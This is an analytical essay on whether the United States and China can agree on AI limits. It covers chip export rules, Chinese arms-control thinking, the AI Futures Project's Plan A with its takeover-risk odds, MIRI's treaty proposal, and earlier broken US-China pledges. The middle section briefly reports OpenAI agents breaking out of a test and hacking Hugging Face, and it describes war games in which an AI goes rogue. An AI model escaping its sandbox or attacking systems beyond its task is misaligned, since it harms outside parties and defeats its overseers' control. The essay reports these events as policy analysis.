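As with nuclear weapons, the country in the lead is proposing limits on AI, and the country behind expects to catch up. But a nuclear force is large enough once it can survive an attack and retaliate, so Wu can imagine China becoming secure enough to bargain while it still has fewer warheads. Nobody has identified a comparable point for AI. If being ahead in AI helps a country get further ahead, the weaker country may never feel that it has enough, and China would be even harder to persuade than it has been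 about nuclear weapons.

The size of the gap also matters, and it depends on what one measures. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos, and users' preferences are a poor measure of a model's ability to hack. Still, even the eight-month gap McGuire estimated is small beside a sixfold difference in warheads. But McGuire puts the gap in the production of computing power at about fifty to one.

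A freeze on data centres would therefore lock in a large American advantage, which is roughly what Chinese strategists fear. A ceiling on what models can do, set somewhat above the present frontier, would stop American developers first and let Chinese developers catch up. The nuclear objection is strong against the freeze but fairly weak against the ceiling, although capability is harder to measure than data-centre capacity.

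### Chips as a test of sincerity

The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether the two governments are sincere about AI. Chinese officials can see whether the United States grants licences, even though they cannot observe its motives.

By that test, the rule of 16 November 2026 was a bad sign. It requires suppliers to get a licence before selling advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is very little for frontier training. Suppliers also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion to China. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers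 have 90 days to obtain approval, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

The Commerce Department wrote the rule at the direction of the National Security Council and the Treasury. The Chinese officials negotiating with Treasury Secretary Bessent were therefore dealing with the head of a department that had helped order the rule.

The Chinese government responded the next day. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", accusing the United States of applying its own law to other countries' trade. He said the rule went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for consultation, according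 to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

Guo also accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security. Xi had used the same phrase in a July speech, quoted in The Korea Times, in which he also called for AI to remain under human control. Chinese leaders link this complaint to AI safety. UCS notes that China similarly insists that negotiators not separate nuclear weapons from the wider relationship. American negotiators who want to keep chips out of the safety talks are therefore asking China to give up a long-standing position before the talks begin.

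The Chinese complaint is partly right. McGuire openly wants tighter controls to widen the American lead, so "holding China back" is a fair description of his plan. He would reply that slowing China's military and hackers is a matter of security. He and the Chinese ministries largely agree about what the controls are for, but disagree about whether slowing another country counts as protecting one's own. But the November rule exempted recommendation systems in online shops and social media, which suggests that it had a narrower target than the whole Chinese technology industry.

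Relaxing the controls hasn't earned the United States much goodwill either. The Fudan researchers report that in May the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. But the American government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes the Chinese government worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. Accepting these terms would also mean recognising American authority over the supply chain. The researchers say China is unlikely to treat "conditional approval" as fair access, particularly now that Chinese designs account for more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped in its market. If restrictions and conditional sales are both signs of bad faith, the United States could show good faith only by selling freely, which none of the American negotiators proposes.

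Some Chinese experts see less planning behind the rule. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the Global Times, in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, that it looked hasty and came from domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". That may worry a negotiating partner more than a containment strategy would, because a promise from Bessent would not bind other departments.

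### The slowdown as a ploy

Chinese state media warned before the September talks that AI safety might become another such tool. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

American calls to slow down AI development have also met with suspicion. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Leia Wang, a scholar at Carnegie, as saying that the Chinese government sees a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". This followed a proposal in September by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that American developers "pace the frontier". Amodei wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that they would have room to slow down. China's foreign ministry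 replied that such "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI.

Amodei was asking American companies to restrain themselves as well, so it is unfair to call his proposal a ploy. But he had said that a slowdown depended on keeping China behind, so a reader in Beijing did not have to guess at a hidden motive. The Fudan researchers had already noticed that Anthropic published a report on 14 May, in the middle of Trump's visit, on loopholes that might let Chinese laboratories close the gap. They also quote Bessent saying that the United States would put "U.S. values" into its AI practices and "roll those out to the world". An American proposal to slow American AI development without first requiring a wider lead would be a better test of Chinese intentions.

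### The Soviet example

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who heads the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and strategists in China in the spring of 2026. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls telling one of them that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

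A single remark from an unnamed person, perhaps half a joke, is weak evidence. McGuire attributes the same belief to leading military strategists but cites no text, and Hiim and Trøan do not mention it in their account of Chinese writing. Some people in Beijing evidently hold the belief, but no good public evidence shows how many.

*Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu's study of the US-Soviet talks and what China might learn from them, could give Chinese readers some support for their suspicion of American proposals. Wu recounts how Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty cover British and French missiles, then agreed to destroy all medium-range missiles, while the Soviet side gradually gave up its demand to link these talks to limits on American missile defence. Wu also describes how Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser,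 added on-site inspections to an American proposal because he knew the Soviet Union would refuse them, which would let him return to the plan he preferred. Chinese officials who know that story have a reason to question the purpose of an American demand for inspections.

Yet Wu concludes that arms control served both superpowers by reducing the risk of war and the cost of weapons. Wu warns against conceding too much to get an agreement, but also against a military build-up so expensive that it leaves a country less secure. Some American hawks also blame the arms race for the Soviet collapse. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy in 2020, said the United States knew how to win arms races and "spend the adversary into oblivion". He meant this as a threat to China, but if he was right about the history, the Soviet collapse is a reason for China to want limits.

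### Promises that depend on the president

Chinese writers cite several examples of American presidents abandoning what their predecessors negotiated. Wu describes how Jimmy Carter dropped the framework that Gerald Ford had reached with the Soviet Union at Vladivostok in 1974. The new Democratic administration did not want to be bound by a Republican agreement, and Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to outdo Kissinger. Negotiating a replacement took until the end of Carter's term, and Carter then withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Wu also says that George W. Bush's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences ended an era of arms control.

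When Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University called the withdrawal "entirely logical" in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*. According to Hiim and Trøan, Ling reasoned that the United States keeps only the treaties that serve its interests. For AI, the Fudan researchers point to the dialogue that began in Geneva, whose second round disappeared from the agenda after Trump returned to office.

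These cases differ. Ford's framework was not yet a treaty. The missile defence treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, which Bush gave. The United States said it was leaving the intermediate-range treaty because Russia had cheated, though Chinese officials called that a pretext. The United States never pretended to comply in these cases while secretly building what it had promised not to build. That would somewhat reassure a partner that could rearm quickly, but it would do much less to reassure one that had fallen years behind by keeping the agreement. The present understandings on AI aren't treaties either, so the next president could drop them in January 2029. China has also suspended talks, usually over Taiwan, so the Americans have a similar complaint.

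### Trust before cooperation

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, offers a broader explanation of why the two governments talk past each other in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). Xiao writes that Western governments tend to think rules, mechanisms and transparency build trust over time, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. In the Western view, an incident hotline is a good place to start because the two sides distrust each other, but in the Chinese view, setting up formal cooperation on a sensitive technology with a deeply distrusted government may carry more risk than benefit.

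However, China has often cooperated without trust. It signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 although it suspected the nuclear powers of using such treaties against it. In Lima, it agreed with the Biden administration on human control of nuclear weapons while objecting to that administration's chip controls. In 2025 it accepted a truce in its trade war with the United States. A year later, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* in The Straits Times still called the truce fragile.

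China had reasons to accept each of these. Either side could answer a breach of the trade truce within days by restoring tariffs or restricting exports. The Lima statement did not take away any capability that China was known to want. The test ban did require China to give something up, but it was a multilateral treaty, and Hiim and Trøan note that Chinese strategists have long worried about isolation in such negotiations. China seems able to accept an agreement without trust when it can retaliate quickly, gives up little or would look bad if it refused. A bilateral limit on frontier models would meet none of these conditions unless the two governments designed it to.

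Wu's account of nuclear talks also suggests that some of what Chinese diplomats call a lack of trust may be a lack of security. The condition Wu describes is confidence that China's own missiles would survive an attack. That confidence depends more on Chinese and American weapons than on American goodwill, so verbal reassurance would do little to increase it.

The United States doesn't always follow the Western theory either. Wu notes that the Pentagon stopped supporting semi-official nuclear dialogues with China in 2019 because the official talks were making no progress. Those dialogues had let Chinese missile officers observe international nuclear discussions and prepare for official ones.

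Xiao considers strategic trust on AI unrealistic for now but recommends that China pursue limited cooperation without waiting for it, for instance on reporting accidents and on safety principles for high-risk uses. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings making a similar argument, that the two countries can reduce AI risks without broad trust.

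### Terms that Chinese scholars would accept

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out three conditions during Trump's visit in May, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The first is reciprocity, with both sides exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models. She said China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews and compliance rules that the United States had written alone. She also wants to limit the scope to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control, critical infrastructure and nuclear command, so that security does not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. Her last condition is openness to developing countries.

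Reciprocity would rule out inspecting data centres only in China, but not inspecting them in both countries. Bounded scope is close to what Center and Brookings want, except that Cai's limits would also protect the cloud services that the November rule restricts. Openness is harder to fit into a dialogue between two governments, and China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

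Other Chinese experts would go further on particular subjects. Xiao wants the two sides to hold joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua, proposes adding detailed "red lines" to the Lima statement and extending it to Britain, France and Russia. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

Wu, the most critical of China's own habits, argues that China should stop seeing arms control mainly as a way to restrain it and learn the value of reassuring an opponent. But Wu thinks American pressure makes this less likely. The United States tried to shame China into nuclear talks in 2020 and failed, and Wu says such coercion confirms China's belief that arms control is a political weapon. This contradicts McGuire's case for maximum pressure, and the failure in 2020 supports Wu's view.

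Jiang Tianjiao, another Fudan scholar, has said that it may take a crisis. Wu hopes China can learn from other countries' crises instead, including the Cold War and the war in Ukraine.

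## The argument that high stakes can overcome distrust

People who think the two governments could still reach a serious agreement on AI mostly accept the former negotiators' account of the past. They reply that in disputes over trade or cyber theft, a government could profit by cheating and survive being cheated. They think AI is different, for these reasons:

- An AI system that escapes human control endangers the country that built it as well as its rival.
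- Each government would therefore lose more from an unrestrained race than from a deal that held both of them back.
- Each has a selfish reason to agree, so neither needs goodwill, only a way to check what the other is doing.

High stakes can overcome distrust only if both governments recognise the danger before either has built the system.

Daniel Kokotajlo has made the most detailed case that high stakes can overcome distrust. He is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit. In July 2026 the group published Plan A, a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The launch post, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo defended it later that month in a long interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's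 author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Reasons for the United States

Kokotajlo's main reason is loss of control. He thinks that under present conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them. He points to an incident that July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He says nuclear weapons never threatened their owners in this way.

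Many American security officials don't expect AI to turn on anyone, so he also offers them reasons that don't depend on that risk. One is that a president or chief executive who commanded superintelligent AI might be able to make himself dictator. He argues that officials who want the United States to beat China because America is a democracy should care whether it remains one. The other reason is the risk of war. If the United States were about to build superintelligence, every other power would have reason to fear for its independence, and one of them might attack first.

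The argument about dictatorship gives most Americans a reason to want limits on AI companies and on the president, but domestic law could set those limits without any deal with China. It is also least persuasive to the president, who would have to sign the deal. Kokotajlo admits that the president and the heads of the AI companies may be tempted to race because they might end up in charge. The argument about war is better suited to diplomacy because American officials only have to believe that China is frightened of what the US is building, whatever they think about how AI will behave.

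### Reasons for China

Kokotajlo thinks China would probably refuse a deal today because its leaders don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe time is on their side. As long as they hold both views, he thinks, they will prefer having no deal. McGuire says much the same.

Kokotajlo sees two ways this could change. Chinese leaders might come to fear loss of control after more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Or they might realise that superintelligence is only a few years away and that the American advantage in compute will keep the United States ahead. They would then have to consider a period of six months or a year in which the United States had superintelligence and they did not. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour it.

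McGuire would tighten export controls, but Kokotajlo thinks they have probably made cooperation less likely, mainly because of smuggling. The Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips in China are, so even if it sincerely wanted a deal, it could not prove that none of them were in a secret project. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

Kokotajlo guessed that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting a deal, because the country in the lead tends to think things are going fine. This is a serious problem for his argument, because a growing American lead would make China more interested in a deal but the United States less so. Of his reasons, only fear of losing control could make both governments want a deal at the same time, and Chinese officials dismissed that fear in Geneva.

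### What each side would give up

In the scenario, the American president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes what follows. For about a year the two countries stop all new training runs, while existing models keep working and each side declares its chips and inspects the other's data centres. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

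- **Slower progress.** The governments slow development whenever they aren't confident that it is safe. AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and they then pause until researchers know how to make stronger systems safe.
- **Open research.** Companies publish how they train their models, though what customers do with the models stays private.
- **Wide diffusion.** Because the methods are public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
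- **Reversibility.** Each government can destroy or disable the data centres that the other has built since the deal began.

Reversibility matters because compute would keep growing during a slowdown. If the deal broke down in 2033, Kokotajlo says, a country that had been a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away. The authors suggest chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. They also suggest that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without bombing the owner's home territory.

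The United States' main concession would be its lead in algorithms, since Chinese companies could read how the best models were made. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession and part of the reason China might agree. In exchange, the deal would lock in an American advantage in compute. Hamamoto reports that the scenario gives the United States 35 percent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent.

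Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the plan, quotes commentators who object to that division. They think China might accept equality with the United States but would never sign a deal that kept it in second place. Chinese strategists make the same complaint about nuclear arms control.

But the proposed shares are generous to China by present standards. They would give the United States 1.75 times as much compute as China, compared with the fifty-to-one gap in production that McGuire estimates. The gap in the compute they can use is smaller, because Chinese companies also buy and rent foreign chips, but Plan A would probably still close most of it. China would formally accept second place, but it would be much closer to the United States than it is now. Kokotajlo assures Americans that "we're not giving up our compute lead", but on these numbers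 they would give up most of it, along with their lead in algorithms.

### The authors' own odds

Five of the plan's six authors estimated how likely the United States is to follow Plan A and each of the main alternatives. One of them, Eli Lifland, also estimated the chance that humans would avoid a takeover by AI systems with their own goals if the United States attempted each one from early 2029. Hamamoto gives the figures.

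| American policy | Chance that it happens (range across five authors) | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | 3–15% | 72% |
| Sabotage Chinese AI and spend the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| Slow American companies through regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| Let the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
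| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

If the last column is right, the second premise of the argument holds, because a race is far more dangerous than a deal. But the numbers are guesses. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and even authors who favour the same plan disagree widely. Kokotajlo gives humanity a 10 percent chance of avoiding a takeover in a race, while his co-author Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55 percent. An American official who put that chance at 95 percent would see much less reason to share algorithms with China.

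80,000 Hours gives the deal higher odds, 5 to 20 percent, but its estimate includes anything like Plan A as well as the plan itself. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's analysis found a roughly 48 percent chance that a deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the range of 3 to 15 percent, that gives only about a 2 to 8 percent chance that the two governments make the deal and keep it working for a decade, and the scenario needs it to work for eleven years.

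The estimate of how long a deal would last is also uncertain. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the launch, AI Futures Project asked for more serious research into how often international agreements decay and how the Chinese Communist Party would see such a deal. The group described itself as "much more knowledgeable about AI than the politics of AI".

Plan A is designed with the expectation that distrust will persist. Alexander says the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart, as arms control agreements often do, so the two countries should get what they need from it within a decade or two. The authors' own answer to whether high stakes will overcome distrust is "probably not". A low chance of success doesn't make Plan A a bad recommendation, since every alternative in the table looks worse to them.

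### The wartime alliance

Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The Soviet Union had been helping Nazi Germany and had attacked Poland and Finland, and Americans would not consider an alliance with it until Hitler invaded it in 1941. After that, the two governments worked together every day on who would attack where and who would supply what. They still did not trust each other, and Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Kokotajlo imagines Plan A working in the same way, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, instead of a treaty that involves little contact once it is signed.

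The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany shows that governments can cooperate closely while spying on each other, and that they can change their minds about an enemy within weeks. But in 1941 the German army was already inside the Soviet Union, so nobody in Moscow needed persuading that it was dangerous. The worst dangers of AI are still forecasts, and the US and Chinese governments disagree about them. Both governments also expect AI to make them richer and stronger, whereas neither wartime ally hoped to gain anything from the German army.

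The Americans tried to keep the Manhattan Project, which was building their most important weapon, secret from the Soviet Union while working with it on almost everything else. Plan A would require the United States and China to publish their research on the technology they consider most important. So although the alliance is a good precedent for joint planning between rivals, it is a poor one for the openness Plan A depends on.

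It also suggests that agreement may come too late. The AI equivalent of the German invasion would be a dangerous system that had already escaped human control. The Soviet Union lost vast territory in 1941 and still had time to recover, but Kokotajlo does not expect a superintelligent AI to give humans that time.

### A hundred war games

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which people play the governments and decide what to do as AI advances. Kokotajlo says that in most of them the United States and China don't agree to a shutdown, but that they have done so "a whole bunch of times". In those games, the two sides agree to unplug their data centres until they can work out what is going on. But they usually do so after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue, when it is too late.

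Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that options that look impossible today will become possible once events are alarming enough. The games are reasonable evidence that people asked to think like a Chinese or American leader don't find a joint shutdown absurd. They can also reveal practical problems, such as who would have to call whom. They are much weaker evidence of what real leaders would do. The players don't have to win an election or keep a party in line, and they know they are in a game about dangerous AI. In many of the games, a rogue AI also settles whether the danger is real, the question that most divides the two governments.

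The timing is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how quickly AI advances in the games, and the people who run them expect very fast progress. Waiting for a crisis is a bad plan if real progress is at least that fast, but if it is slower, there may be more small disasters along the way, and leaders could react to one of them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has suggested a way round this, which Mowshowitz quotes. People who disagree about AI would decide in advance which events would make them more open to a slowdown, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. Buterin had in mind the two camps in the public argument over AI, but governments could do the same. One might sign because it expects the events to happen, and another because it expects that they won't. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour such a promise,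 because people have already rushed past several things they once called red lines.

### Friedman on political will

Friedman thinks Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that both sides would want to keep. The two governments may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the research, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. The terms that make Plan A attractive to China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman argues that inspections can't solve this because they show whether a country is keeping its promises but don't give it a reason to continue, especially after a change of leader or a shift in power.

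The essay also rejects the idea that Chinese leaders will agree once they understand the danger. They might understand it and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international arrangement that exposed their research and limited the Party. Remler suspected this of the Chinese officials in Geneva.

Friedman also has practical objections. China is good at directing companies and building things quickly, but bad at independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The American government is better at openness but can't simply command private companies, and Congress or the courts could obstruct a president who tried. Plan A needs each country to acquire the other's strengths in about three years. Friedman also thinks that if data centres are easy to destroy, a rival might be tempted to strike first, or might strike by mistake during a false alarm.

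In the interview, Kokotajlo answers the general complaint that the plan is unrealistic. He agrees that it won't happen by default, but says people are often wrong about how fast what is politically possible can change. He cites the Trump administration, which went from opposing almost all AI regulation to blocking the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models over fears that users could get round its safeguards. He is happy for negotiators to add and remove concessions until both sides are satisfied.

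The Trump example shows that a government can quickly restrain a company in its own country, but it gives little evidence about whether the same government would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Adjusting the concessions helps only if some set of terms would suit both sides. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the plan, thinks there may be no such terms if China insists on equality and the United States insists on staying ahead.

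Mowshowitz hopes that advanced AI will create so much to share that the two sides reach an agreement, and Alexander similarly expects "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". Such a surplus would help settle disputes over money. But if each government wants to be stronger than the other, the surplus can't satisfy both, because only one can be ahead.

Friedman would still pursue cooperation, but in small steps. The two governments would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either could take back, and would treat something like Plan A as a distant possibility. Much of the disagreement is about how much time there is. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, Friedman's gradual approach would probably not get far enough before then. If superintelligence is decades away, it is clearly better,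 because the two countries could study the danger without taking on the burdens of Plan A.

### Calls for a longer halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants a stricter agreement. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft text. Governments would forbid developing superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe, which might take decades. MIRI admits that nobody will adopt the agreement immediately, and presents it as an end goal to be reached in stages.

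MIRI also thinks it would be a mistake to wait for a crisis. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a more modest policy in which governments would only prepare to stop AI research later. It advises against this, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become any clearer before it is too late. The annotations also mention that START, a 1991 nuclear arms treaty, took nine years to negotiate. At that speed, talks that began now would finish in 2035.

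A halt would be simpler to negotiate than Plan A in some ways, because the governments wouldn't have to agree on how fast to proceed or when a more powerful model was safe to build. But it would lock in the American lead in models for as long as the halt lasted, an outcome Chinese strategists fear.

Plan A says that an indefinite halt might be better than the plan it proposes, but predicts that a halt would break down within a decade or so and be followed by another race. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but says in comments that Mowshowitz quotes that attempting it might still produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

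Some people closer to the industry and government also think an agreement is possible. Hamamoto reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, has argued in Townhall that Trump has the leverage to make a deal with China.

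### Ngo on domestic politics

Richard Ngo, a researcher who advised on Plan A, thinks Plan A gives too much weight to the US-China race. He expects AI to disrupt politics in both countries well before anyone builds superintelligence. Republicans and Democrats each fear what the other party, or companies friendly to it, could do with powerful AI. Chinese leaders care a great deal about stability, and widely available AI could give their citizens new ways to express discontent. Each government might then slow AI down for its own reasons. Ngo also worries that people who keep describing a race make one more likely.

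Kokotajlo largely accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan was "too DC-brained", because it assumed that the United States could not regulate AI until other countries did. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies, see what China does, and propose a deal if China races ahead.

As a possible first step, he suggests that frontier companies cut the share of their compute they use for research and training from what he thinks is about half to 20 percent, and use the other 80 percent to serve customers. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. In September he recommended a stricter version to a Senate subcommittee, which would cut the share for AI research to something like 10 percent.

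He doesn't think China would gain much ground, because Chinese developers rely so heavily on American ideas, leaks and distillation that slowing American AI would slow theirs too. This is plausible for companies following the leaders, but less so for companies that have nearly caught up. If Chinese models began to overtake American ones, Congress would come under pressure to repeal the limits.

Mowshowitz worries instead that any proposal that plays down American distrust of China will seem naive to people in Washington. Regulating American companies first would also weaken one of Kokotajlo's reasons for China to want a deal, since a slower American programme is less frightening. But it would answer a common Chinese complaint that American calls for a slowdown depend on keeping China behind. Chinese officials could watch American companies obey the limits before anyone asked China to accept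 inspections.

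## How earlier US-China agreements fared

The former negotiators' scepticism rests on a list of agreements that went wrong. Kimmel lists talks that a political crisis ended, a phone line that nobody answered, and a promise that nobody could enforce. The list omits the agreements that worked and doesn't show whether the failures had a common cause. People who expect high stakes to change things are assuming that earlier agreements failed because neither government had much to lose. If they failed because keeping them meant giving up too much, because compliance was impossible to check, or because a quarrel over Taiwan got in the way, higher stakes may not help much.

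### Xi's two promises in 2015

Xi Jinping made two promises beside Barack Obama at the White House on 25 September 2015, and both now appear on American lists of broken Chinese commitments.

The better-known agreement concerned hacking. Each government said it would not conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. Ordinary espionage was still allowed, so a government could steal a missile design for its own army but not a solar panel design to give to a manufacturer. The two sides also agreed to set up a high-level dialogue on cybercrime (Rennack and Theohary, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*), and Xi spoke of a hotline. At their 2015 news conference, Obama said the question was whether action would follow the words (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*).

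China seemed at first to keep the pledge. Nine months after it was made, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was complying. The best figures came from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 hacking groups it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. It counted more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

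However, the decline began too early for the pledge to have caused it. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates it from mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure. The Justice Department had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and shortly before the summit, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. The pledge itself looks like another result of that pressure.

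The count also covers only what FireEye could see, mostly on its customers' networks. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that many observers thought Chinese groups had simply become quieter and more selective, and hackers who take only a few chosen files are harder to notice.

Even a break-in visible to everyone might not have shown whether China was keeping its pledge. FireEye found 13 groups still getting into corporate networks after the pledge, including one that collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. Because both armies and businesses use such software, whether the theft broke the agreement depended on who received the data in China, which no outsider could know.

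The cybercrime dialogue last met in October 2017. A year later a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was breaking the agreement, and in December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from companies in a dozen countries on behalf of China's security ministry. China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated and said China had never supported the theft of trade secrets. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the threat of economic sanctions had lost much of its force. The episode is probably the best evidence for McGuire's belief that pressure works, because China changed its behaviour for two or three years, although it could partly replace the practice it gave up with quieter spying.

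Xi's other promise was about the reefs that China was turning into islands in the South China Sea. He said the construction did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization". By the end of 2016, satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on several of the islands, and in 2018 American officials reported missiles on three of them. China answered that it was putting limited defences on its own territory, and that American warships were the ones militarising the sea.

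Xi's promise not to militarize the islands failed even though anyone with a satellite photograph could check it. He had stated only an intention, without defining "militarization", moments after saying that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times. The United States had offered nothing in return and named no penalty for breaking the promise. The runways were also far more valuable to China with missiles to protect them.

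### Arms for Taiwan, missiles for Pakistan

China's oldest complaint of this kind is about American arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the Reagan administration said that these sales would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. Ten years later President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters. China called this a breach of the communiqué and has said the same about many sales since.

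The United States replies that the reduction always depended on China's commitment to a peaceful settlement with Taiwan. Reagan wrote that condition into an internal memorandum, but the communiqué only implies it. He also assured Taiwan that the United States had not set a date for ending the sales and had not agreed to consult Beijing about them. Successive presidents have therefore had different understandings with Beijing and Taipei, and it's hard to satisfy both. In May 2026 Trump acknowledged discussing a pending sale with Xi. CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* points out that presidents as far back as Reagan had promised not to do this.

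The two governments agree on the facts here because the United States announces its sales publicly. They disagree about an unwritten condition, and inspectors could not settle that disagreement.

In the 1990s the United States had a similar complaint about Chinese missiles. It wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, voluntary guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly what a simple nuclear weapon needs. China promised to do so in 1991 and 1992 and reaffirmed this in October 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. In between, it supplied Pakistan with parts of the M-11, a missile whose advertised range was slightly under the limit. The 1994 statement also covered missiles that could reach the limit with a lighter load.

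China repeatedly won relief from US sanctions by promising to restrict its missile exports. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993, and both times lifted them after little more than a year, when China promised to comply. In 1999 the CIA still found Chinese organisations increasing their help to Pakistan's missile programme. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) describes the next bargain, in November 2000. China promised not to help any country develop missiles above the limit and to publish a list of controlled exports. In return, the Clinton administration waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed considering applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets.

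China took until August 2002 to issue the export rules it had promised, and meanwhile the United States imposed new sanctions on a Chinese company. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2003) still listed Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Libya as recipients of Chinese technology. But the promises did some good. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) judged that China, once considered the main source of such exports, had scaled them back. Each promise was more specific than the last, and the dispute moved from missiles sold by the state to parts sold by companies. The exports shrank over ten years, though an official who remembers only the violations will call the record a failure.

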